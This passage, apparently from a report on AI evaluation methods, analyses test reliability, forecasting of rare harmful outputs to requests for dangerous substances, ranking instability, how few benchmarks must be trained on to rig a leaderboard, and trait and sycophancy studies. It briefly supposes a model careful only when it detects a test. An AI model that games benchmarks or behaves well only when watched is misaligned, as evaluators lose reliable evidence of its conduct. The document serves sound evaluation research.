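A battery is *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if it measures what it claims to measure. Evaluators can improve reliability simply by adding more items of the same kind. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores between AI models that reflects lasting differences between them, as opposed to chance. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of a battery that is k times as long:

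new reliability = k · R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · R)

Here R is the reliability of the original battery. If R is 0.60, doubling the battery gives 1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75, and quadrupling it gives 2.4 ÷ 2.8 = 0.86. The formula assumes that the new items measure the same thing as the old ones and measure it equally well.

The calculation is the same whatever the battery measures. If a battery meant to measure honesty actually measures how readily models apologise, a version four times as long will measure apologising more precisely. Suppose the original scores have a correlation of 0.30 with how honestly the models behave in real use. Doubling the number of items reduces noise and raises the correlation to 0.34, and quadrupling it raises the correlation to 0.36. Even an infinitely long battery of the same kind would raise it only to 0.39.

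Truong and Koyejo use the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity. A test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a test that predicts an outcome isn't necessarily a valid measure of anything. Accurate predictions may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, but a score that predicts well without measuring the cause can stop predicting when the situation changes. For example, if current models that apologise readily also happen to be honest, a developer could break the connection by training the next model to apologise more.

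### Behaviour too rare to appear in the tests

Trait models are least helpful for rare failures, because they need a mixture of passes and failures to estimate anything. If an AI model never fails, the evaluator can only put an upper limit on its failure rate, as described earlier. After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% limit is about 3/n. For 300 runs it is about 1%, because a model that fails in 1% of runs would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, and that limit would still apply only to the distribution the runs came from.

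Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from tests that produced no harmful answers. A request that a model refuses in one run may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer in another. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate it from the probability the model assigns to each token, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without running the request a million times.

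Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores will often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

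Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the riskiest request's elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluator who ran each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

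To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

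The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

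These forecasts extend a result only to more requests from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and in their experiment they drew both sets from one pool of generated requests. Real attackers also change their approach after a refusal, which the experiment on dangerous substances excluded. For most of their tests, the researchers measured the probability of a chosen text or keyword as a proxy for useful instructions, but a model could word such instructions in many other ways.

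*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each tested request, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed a chosen risk level. If F is the share of requests at or below that level, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. When one request in 10,000 exceeds the level, the chance is about 1% for 100 new requests and 63% for 10,000. This calculation assumes that new requests are drawn independently from the same distribution as the tests, so the forecast could be too high or too low if the model's users or their requests change.

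## Re-analysis of score tables: how added tests change averages and rankings

Evaluators often want to know which of two models is safer, rather than how safe either one is. They usually average each model's scores and compare the averages. Suppose each score below is the share of a set of requests that the model handled safely:

| Test | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
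| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| *Average of 1 and 2* | *0.850* | *0.825* | *+0.025* |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| *Average of all three* | *0.767* | *0.800* | *−0.033* |

A leads after two tests and B leads after three, although neither model has changed.

Whether the third test corrected an error depends on what the average was supposed to estimate. If the evaluator drew all three tests at random from one large pool, the third test adds data about that pool. The first two tests were not enough to rank the models, because A's average lead of 0.025 had a standard error of 0.075. After the third test, B leads by 0.033, with a standard error of 0.073, so the evaluator still doesn't know which model is safer across the pool.

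Suppose instead that tests 1 and 2 use short chats and test 3 uses a long programming job. The first average then gives programming no weight and the second gives it a third, so they measure different things and both can be correct. If tests 2 and 3 are weighted equally, A leads only when test 1 has more than half the total weight. How much test 1 should count depends on how people will use the model, so it can't be calculated from the scores.

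A test can even reverse the ranking without adding any information. If the evaluator adds an exact copy of test 2, the models tie at 0.833, and a second copy puts B ahead, 0.838 to 0.825. A redundant test is harmless when an evaluator is ruling out candidate systems, but in an average it gives extra weight to whatever it repeats, so a battery with ten rewordings of one scenario counts that scenario ten times.

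Adding a test to a set of k tests reverses two models' ranking by average score if the trailing model beats the leader on the new test by more than k times the current lead. That margin can be small even when the set is large. The leaderboards that Oh (2026) analysed in *Position* included the HELM evaluation project's run of MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects. The top two models were 0.0007 apart, so a 58th subject would swap them if the second model did better on it by more than about four percentage points.

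### Tests as voters, models as candidates

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply it to score tables by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only the order in which each test ranks the models, which avoids adding up scores on different scales. A common ranking-based measure is the *win rate*, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over all tests.

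Adding a third model can't change the order of A and B under averaging, because each average uses only that model's own scores. Under win rates it can. Suppose there are five tests:

- On three of them, the order is A, B, C.
- On the other two, it is B, C, A.

Without C, A has three wins and B has two. With C, A has six wins (three over B and three over C), and B has seven (two over A and five over C). B moves ahead, although C never beats B and no result between A and B has changed.

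Adding copies of a test can also reverse this kind of ranking. With only A and B in the table, adding two copies of a test that B won would turn A's 3–2 lead into a 4–3 lead for B.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that rules based on rankings can't avoid all such problems. With three or more models, no rule that uses only the tests' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the tests' rankings are.
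- It puts one model above another if every test does.
- It doesn't simply follow one test regardless of the others.
- It orders two models using only how the tests order those two.

The win rate breaks the last condition. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) tested how often this matters. Each run started with two random systems from the 30 on the GLUE language benchmark and added the other 28 one at a time. Under the Borda count, which gives the same order as the win rate when no scores tie, an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked about eight times per run. This happened about three times per run under the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents a model beats on a majority of tests, and never with averages.

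### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tests in a suite disagree, and how easily someone could disturb the suite's overall ranking. For n tests and m models, their measure of disagreement is:

diversity = 1 − 12Σ ÷ (n²(m³ − m))

Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total across all tests and the average rank total. Diversity is 0 if every test gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the five-test example, the rank totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, averaging 10. Σ is therefore 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and diversity is 1 − 168/600 = 0.72.

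They measured stability by corrupting the answer keys. Suppose someone replaces part of the key for test 1 in the table above with random answers. Every model's score on that test moves the same fraction of the way towards the chance level, so A still leads on the test, but by less. Randomising just over half of the key cuts A's lead on test 1 below 0.05, which puts B ahead on the average of the first two tests. Randomising the whole key has the same effect on the ranking as deleting the test.

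Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant because they preserve each test's own ranking. They searched for the combination of noise levels that disturbed the overall ranking most, in seven suites that average their scores. The results for three of them were:

| Suite | Tests | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
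| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

A random shuffle would reverse about half the pairs, so the worst noise pattern left OpenLLM's ranking no closer to its original order than a random one would be. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs reversed was 0.96.

Some of these "irrelevant" changes do alter what the average measures, because the search could randomise 99% or more of a test's answers, which comes close to deleting the test. Even when the search had to keep at least half of every answer key, it could reverse the order of 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs and move one model about 45 places. OpenLLM's 100 models were also the best of several thousand, and tests are more likely to disagree about models of similar quality.

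For eleven suites that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models and searched for weaker models whose addition would most disturb the order of the top models. In over half of the suites, at least one top model moved by half the length of the list or more. Seven of these suites had only 26 models each, so the list had about five models and such a move was about two places. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61 for pairs reversed, possibly because the researchers had to fill in missing scores.

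Part of the trade-off is mathematically unavoidable. If every test ranks the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change the overall order, and the more the tests disagree, the more the weights matter. In the experiments, none of the real suites clearly avoided the trade-off. An evaluator could therefore make a safety ranking more stable by dropping the tests that disagree with the rest, but this carries the same risk as removing items that fit the Rasch model badly.

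### Conditions under which rankings behave well

Deciding each pair of models by a simple majority removes the influence of third models. In the five-test example, A beats B by 3–2 whether or not C is in the table. However, majorities can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a case in HELM's results for formal logic, where the voters were three metrics rather than three tests:

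| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The researchers found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings, but the order of two models can again depend on which other models are included. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models on high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but its speed was between those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 subjects.

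Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, and real rankings may be more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* examines three kinds of order:

- **Single-peaked:** the models fit along a line so that each metric has a favourite, and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models contains a group that each metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
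- **Distance-restricted:** any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

If the number of metrics is odd, any one of these conditions prevents majorities from forming a cycle, even when different models win on different metrics. On questions about human ageing, for example, a later version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed and an earlier GPT-4 on answer length. These rankings are single-peaked when the earlier GPT-4 is placed between the other two models, and it beat each of them on two of the three metrics.

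The researchers checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects in 41% of the combinations, group separability in 35% and the distance restriction in 13%. At least one condition held on every subject in 46.5%. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for majorities to give a consistent ranking, which they did in 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

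Much of this success came from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. With three accuracy metrics, which differ mainly in how strictly they match the answer, 99.98% of cases were single-peaked, compared with only 40% for one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Most of the model sets also had only three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often. Only four of 80 datasets from OpenML, another collection, met any of the conditions, though 40 still had a consistent majority ranking.

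These figures don't show how often different *tests* would meet the conditions. But each condition must hold for all the voters together (here, the tests), so adding a test can break it but can't restore it. An evaluator who relies on one of these conditions has to check it again whenever a test is added.

### Whether more tests settle the order

Oh checked whether the model with the better average was also better in other ways, using up to 20 leading models on each of ten leaderboards. A lead passed if it met three requirements:

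- The average lead was more than 0.2 times its standard deviation across tests.
- The leading model won more than 60% of the tests.
- The *breakdown point* was above 20%. This is the smallest share of tests whose removal would wipe out the lead.

Just over half of about 1,700 pairs failed at least one requirement. The rate was 39% on MMLU and 75% on a set of 72 time-series datasets scored by squared error, so having many tests didn't guarantee a reliable ranking. When Oh drew smaller samples of MMLU subjects, the failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with 57. Oh's explanation is that tests in one benchmark share sources and formats, so their results are correlated and extra tests add little independent evidence.

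The explanation is plausible, but Oh argues for the correlation without measuring it. The experiment would probably have given much the same result with independent tests, because the three requirements describe how evenly a lead is spread across tests, rather than how much evidence there is for it. A model that wins 55% of a large pool of tests will win about 55% of a sample from it, however large the sample. B's lead in the three-test example meets all three requirements, although the standard error is twice as large as the lead. The experiment does show that more tests don't turn an uneven lead into a consistent one.

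There is a separate statistical reason to worry about correlation. If A's leads on any two tests have a correlation of ρ, then k tests estimate the average lead only as precisely as this number of independent tests:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, 7 tests are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, 57 are equivalent to 3.2, and no number is equivalent to more than 3.4. If the multiple-choice format favours A, all 57 multiple-choice subjects would repeat that advantage, and the results would be weak evidence of how A compares with B when users ask open questions. More tests of the same kind can improve a battery's reliability without removing this error, and a few tests in another format would do more to reduce it.

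### How many scores have to change

A ranking can also be wrong because some of its scores are wrong, for example when a developer has trained a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the fewest tests on which a model would need better scores to rank first. They assumed that training on a test raises the model's score on that test to 100% and changes nothing else.

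When scores are averaged, a model's total deficit is its average deficit multiplied by the number of tests. Adding up its possible gains, largest first, until they cover that total gives the fewest tests it would have to cheat on to catch up. In the three-test example, A trails by 0.033 on average, or 0.10 in total. It could gain up to 0.40 on test 3, so cheating on that one test would be enough.

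The researchers did this for every model on MMLU (22 models and 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks). The median numbers of tests were:

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority on each pair | 29 | 12 |
| Win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These medians describe a typical model, which may start far from the top, but the models just below the leader matter more. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach the top with five subjects or fewer under averaging, compared with one (5%) under win rates. Both counts include the current leader, which needs no changes, so five subjects would be enough for two other models under averaging and for none under win rates.

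The win rate is thus the hardest rule to manipulate by changing scores, although adding weak models can change its results. HELM's organisers used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the table. An evaluator has to choose a rule based on whether the scores or the set of models is more likely to change.

### Batteries as points in a space

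Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, takes a more abstract approach. Each battery is a point in a space, and a good scoring rule should give similar scores to batteries that are close together. Three things fix a battery's position: the pass mark for each test, the way results on different tests depend on one another, and the relative amounts of resources such as time and money. The distance between two batteries is:

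d = α · W₁ + β · (total difference in pass marks) + γ · (difference in resources)

The evaluator chooses the weights α, β and γ. W₁ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution of results into the other. A family of scores is *regular* if, for some constant L, two scores never differ by more than L times the distance.

Chojecki proves that two regular scoring rules agree on all batteries if they agree on a certain infinite list of simple ones, which includes a battery arbitrarily close to any other. He also concludes that an agent's scores on a finite set of batteries can limit how low it scores on the rest. For example, suppose the scores on two batteries differ by at most twice the distance between them (L = 2), and every possible battery lies within 0.01 of one that the evaluator has run. Then an AI agent that scores at least 0.80 on every battery the evaluator has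 run will score at least 0.78 on any other.

The theorem relies on a version of the distance W₁ that compares the agent's own results on the two batteries. The evaluator therefore can't call an untested battery close to a tested one without knowing how the agent would do on it, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out. A battery of chats and a battery of programming jobs may look alike to a reader and still be far apart if the agent is honest in only one. The paper assumes that scores are regular in this sense and reports no experiments to test this assumption.

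The continuity result does not cover added tests. The distance compares batteries that share what Chojecki calls a skeleton, meaning the number of tests and their grouping into families. Lowering a pass mark slightly moves a battery a short distance within the space, but adding a test changes the skeleton and so moves the battery to a different part of the space.

Pass marks cause another difficulty, because a tiny change in performance can make the score jump. With a pass mark of 0.80, a result of 0.799 fails and 0.801 passes. Chojecki nevertheless treats thresholds as continuous when applying the theorem to a composite score for AI agents. The proof requires smoothed thresholds, which give partial credit near the pass mark.

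For a plain average of scores between 0 and 1, continuity is easy to prove directly. Adding one test to k existing tests changes the average by at most 1/(k + 1), which is about 33 percentage points when k is 2 and 1.7 when k is 57. But a change of 1.7 points could still reverse the order of the two leading models on MMLU.

### What the columns stand for

A score table can show how much a summary depends on the choice of tests, but not whether a disposition to behave safely produced the scores. Every average, win rate, diversity value and breakdown point depends only on the scores, not on what the tests measure. If test 1 had measured arithmetic instead of safe behaviour, with the same scores, A and B would still have swapped places after the third test.

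As in the honesty example, a failure may reflect a lack of ability, so A's 0.60 on test 3 doesn't prove that A takes more risks in long jobs. But analysing the table can show that the ranking depends on this one result, so test 3 is where to look for the cause.

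## Trait studies: does a pattern found on some tasks appear on others?

An evaluator who calls a model careful expects it to be careful on tasks that weren't in the tests too. Researchers can check this by measuring one behaviour in many models on many tasks. If the models that score high on one task tend to score high on the rest, that is some evidence of a lasting trait. If every task ranks the models differently, "careful" only describes how a model handled one task.

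Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, ran this check on records of AI agents. An agent here is a language model connected to tools by a *harness*, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. They selected 27,803 of 345,667 published benchmark runs. The selected runs cover 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task, such as software engineering, web browsing and office work.

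### Three requirements for a trait

Zhao and colleagues measured 318 features of these runs. Of these, 211 are functional features, which describe what the agent did. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the behaviours in each step, such as planning, retrieving information or executing a command. The functional features record how often each label appears, at what stage, and which labels accompany or follow it. The other 107 are linguistic features, which describe how the agent wrote, such as the share of its words that were "we" or negations.

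Some tasks and harnesses call for more planning than others, so the researchers first subtracted the average effect of each task and each harness. A feature then had to meet three requirements:

- Two random halves of a model's runs on the same task give similar averages. The reliability, calculated over all models and tasks, must be at least 0.7.
- Models that score high on one task tend to score high on others. The average correlation over pairs of tasks must be at least 0.3.
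- Models differ from one another. At least 10% of the variation between runs must lie between models, and the rest can lie between runs of the same model.

The first requirement left 179 features, the second 118 and the third 79, of which 31 are functional and 48 linguistic. Four of the 79 show how differently a feature can do on the three:

| Feature | Within a task | Across tasks | Share of variation between models |
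|---|---|---|---|
| Transition entropy | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Share of "retrieval" labels | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Share of "reflection" labels | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Use of "we" | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

### From one task to the next

*Transition entropy* measures how hard it is to predict an agent's next type of action from its current one. It is low for an agent that always plans, then runs a command, then checks the result.

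With a reliability of 0.98, a fresh set of runs on the same task would put the models in almost the same order. With a correlation of 0.64 between tasks, models' averages on one task account for about 41% of the variation between models on another. The 0.36 means that nearly two thirds of the variation is between runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's usual level.

If the averages are normally distributed, two models picked at random would keep their order about 94% of the time on fresh runs of the same task, but only about 72% of the time on a different task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

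Chance error explains almost none of this fall, because the averages within a task are nearly exact. The models change their behaviour by different amounts from task to task, so even unlimited runs of one task would raise its correlation with another only from 0.64 to 0.65. If every pair of tasks is equally correlated, averaging over four tasks would raise the correlation with a new task to 0.75, and averaging over an unlimited number would raise it to 0.80. An evaluator who can run more tests would therefore learn more from new kinds of task than from repeats.

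Transition entropy is one of the features that carry over better across tasks. The 31 functional features that passed all have a reliability of at least 0.85 within a task, but their median correlation across tasks is 0.51. A more reliable feature does not always carry over better. Retrieval, for example, is more reliable than reflection within a task but correlates much less across tasks.

### Fewer traits than features

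Many of the 79 features rise and fall together, so Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations. They found two functional factors. A "planful" model states its next move at almost every step, and a "deliberate" one analyses what it has just seen before it acts. They also found four linguistic factors, which they named talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

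The researchers then left out each kind of task in turn and repeated the whole analysis on the other eleven. Comparing each result with the full analysis shows what changes when a twelfth kind of task is added. On average, 87% of the functional features that passed in either analysis passed in both, as did 94% of the linguistic ones. The two functional factors were nearly the same every time, but the number of linguistic factors ranged from three to six. For instance, adding software engineering to the other eleven reduced it from six to four.

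The list of functional traits is therefore fairly stable when tests are added. But each comparison shares eleven of its twelve kinds of task, and it looks at which features belong together. It doesn't test whether a model's planfulness on eleven kinds of task predicts its planfulness on the twelfth.

The kinds of task are also less varied than they look. Just over half of the analysed runs came from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks fall into six of the twelve categories. Its "science" and "security" tasks share a format, so models may behave more consistently across them than they would between a terminal task and a customer conversation.

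The labels are a more serious weakness. A human annotator labelled 56 steps, and agreement with GPT-OSS-120B's labels was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 steps and the human in 11. For reflection, the most consistent functional feature across tasks, agreement was slightly worse than chance, though the label was rare and the sample tiny. If a labeller misread a model's phrasing in the same way on every task, the resulting feature would be consistent but wrongly named. The linguistic features avoid this problem because they are simple word counts.

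Their factor names can still mislead. In this study, a "responsible" model is one that writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". Nobody measured whether such a model takes more care with other people's files, as a buyer might expect from the name.

### Asking the model about itself

Most trait studies of language models use questionnaires instead. A common one is the Big Five Inventory, in which people rate 44 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. The ratings are combined into scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

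Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave this inventory and a test of darker traits to models of many sizes. They asked the questions in 250 random orders, with the randomness in the models' output turned off. Earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, so a new order changed what the model had read before each question. Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

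This is a noticeable shift for one question. If the figure refers to single questions, trait scores should shift less, because each averages about nine questions. A trait score would shift by about 0.1 if its questions shifted independently.

Tosato and colleagues compared the effect of paraphrasing each question 100 ways with the effect of reordering. Paraphrasing caused significantly more variation than reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. Keeping the conversation history made the smaller models much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. The reported p-value for those four is below 0.001, but the rank test used can't give a value that low with only four data points. The analysis must have used something smaller than models as its data points, probably questions, so it is weak evidence about other large models.

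The order of the answer options can also affect a model's answers. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed *option-order symmetry* as a necessary condition for a reliable questionnaire, meaning that the answer should stay the same when the options change places. A model that always picks the first option would fail this condition, because it would strongly agree with a statement under one order and strongly disagree under the reverse. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes researchers averaging over repeated assessments to reduce the effect of option order. Averaging can hide the failure, because this model would look moderate when its answers under both orders are averaged.

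Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, offer software that records the prompt, model, settings and questionnaire in one file, so that others can repeat a test exactly. They found that asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format, reduced the share of responses that their rule-based check rejected from 1.99% to 1.17%. In 11,000 responses from each Qwen 2.5 model, self-rated agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with model size. Tosato and colleagues found the same trend with different prompts and more model families, so it doesn't depend on one wording. But both studies included Qwen 2.5 and measured only the models' self-ratings.

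A score can also be repeatable across conversations but change during one, and running the same opening prompt 50 times would not reveal that change. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models answer a clinical questionnaire in the role of a patient. For five of six models, scores varied by about 2–4% between separate runs, but over nine exchanges of neutral conversation, the scores of four out of five models drifted upwards. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that self-reports were steady between turns 6 and 18, but observers' ratings of how strongly the models displayed their assigned characters fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

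### Whether the human traits reappear

When people complete the Big Five Inventory, their answers to statements such as "is talkative" and "is reserved" correlate, and the statements fall into five groups. Whether the same groups appear in language models' answers depends on what varies in the data.

Correlations between answers to related statements do appear when one model plays many different people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models answered as simulated individuals, and statements about talkativeness, reserve and assertiveness fell into the same group for all four models shown. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) also created variation artificially, by combining biographical descriptions with different instructions to get 1,250 sets of answers. Such correlations may reflect what a model has learned about which human traits go together,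 rather than its own dispositions.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which answers within each scale agreed closely, but the Big Five grouping was missing or fitted badly. Contreras therefore wrote new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Factor analysis of 25 models' answers gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None correlated significantly with any Big Five trait after correction for multiple comparisons.

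### Self-description against behaviour

Contreras then tested whether these self-descriptions predicted behaviour. Each model answered 20 ordinary prompts five times, which gave 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
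|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| *Average* | *0.09* | *0.51* |

The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences between the models. The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual standards, but it mostly failed to predict these differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's answers described it as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

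With only 25 models, the results for single factors are uncertain. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The average is less uncertain, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

The questionnaire results didn't even carry over to another kind of questionnaire item. Contreras wrote 240 statements for models to rate and 60 scenarios with four possible responses, both meant to measure the same 12 tendencies. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Adding more rated statements would have made the scores look more dependable without revealing this mismatch.

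The choice of judge also matters. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in agent runs. Self-rated extraversion had a correlation of 0.07 with their energetic factor, and self-rated conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.12 with planfulness. Agreeableness had a correlation of −0.20 with the responsible factor, though they expected a positive one. They report that matched traits and behaviour usually correlate at about 0.30 in people. Their p-values imply a sample of about 65 models. At that sample size, the 95% confidence intervals extend up to about 0.31 for extraversion and 0.35 for conscientiousness,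 so a correlation of 0.30 is still just possible for those two pairs. The interval for agreeableness extends only to about 0.05, which rules out a correlation of 0.30.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models psychological tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (changing an answer to match the user's opinion). About 24% of the links between self-described traits and task behaviour were significant, and only 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people. They fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, so these links compare runs of the same model under different prompts and settings. Small differences between such runs may be mostly noise, and a language model that described itself the same way every time could show no link, however accurate the description. The result is therefore weaker evidence about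 differences *between* models than Contreras's is.

Their experiment with assigned personalities is a more direct test. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

This also weakens a common argument for questionnaires. *MindShift* (2025) told models to adopt certain traits and found that scores on a clinical personality inventory moved in the expected direction 95–100% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the scales measure personality in language models. The result shows that the test can detect an instruction, as with the prompted levels in the band model of propensity. The results on agreeableness show that self-ratings can follow such an instruction while behaviour stays the same.

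### The case for psychological batteries

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that evaluators need trait profiles because an accuracy score does not show how a model fails. They propose measuring properties such as calibration and resistance to suggestion under varied conditions, and limiting each profile to one domain and one version of the model. Their argument is conceptual. Both work for the company Evolutionairy AI.

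The main objection is that a test validated on people may not measure the same thing in a model. A person who agrees with "worries a lot" can draw on memories of worrying, whereas a model may be reproducing what assistants usually write about themselves. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that such testing may be "prompt archaeology", which finds the wording that triggers a consistent answer rather than finding a stable disposition.

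One reply is to write questions suited to language models, but the results so far are poor. Tosato and colleagues found that answers to adapted questions were no more stable than answers to the originals, and Contreras's new questions still did not predict behaviour.

A better reply is to score behaviour directly instead of relying on self-descriptions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin largely agree. They point out that a model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly calibrated, and they warn against fixed checklists that models could memorise. Scoring behaviour makes the objection about human instruments much weaker, because measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure requires no theory of human personality. But the evaluator still has to show that behaviour under one kind of pressure predicts behaviour under another.

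### What the correlations leave open

A trait that appears on every task sampled may still have several possible causes. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models scored much lower on the "responsible" factor, with a correlation of −0.68 between score and release date. Suppose this correlation held on every task and nothing else linked a model's scores on different tasks. Release date alone would then produce a correlation of 0.46 between scores on any two tasks, enough to pass the requirement of 0.3. The trait would separate 2024 models from 2026 models, but it wouldn't help choose between two models released in the same month.

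The researchers suggest that training for agent work made models terser and more inclined to plan. This is plausible, but developers changed many other things over the same period. Harnesses may also explain some of the change, because the adjustment for them subtracts one average effect per harness and can't correct for a harness that makes one model plan more and another plan less. Controlled experiments, covered in the next section, are better suited to finding causes.

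The correlations also cannot show what would happen in a setting unlike all those sampled. Averaging over many tasks would raise the correlation with a new task to an estimated 0.80, but this estimate assumes that the new task comes from the same range. All of Zhao and colleagues' runs came from benchmarks, so a model that is careful only when it detects a test could be careful on all 12 kinds of task but still make careless mistakes when working with a customer.

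## Experiments that change one feature of the situation at a time

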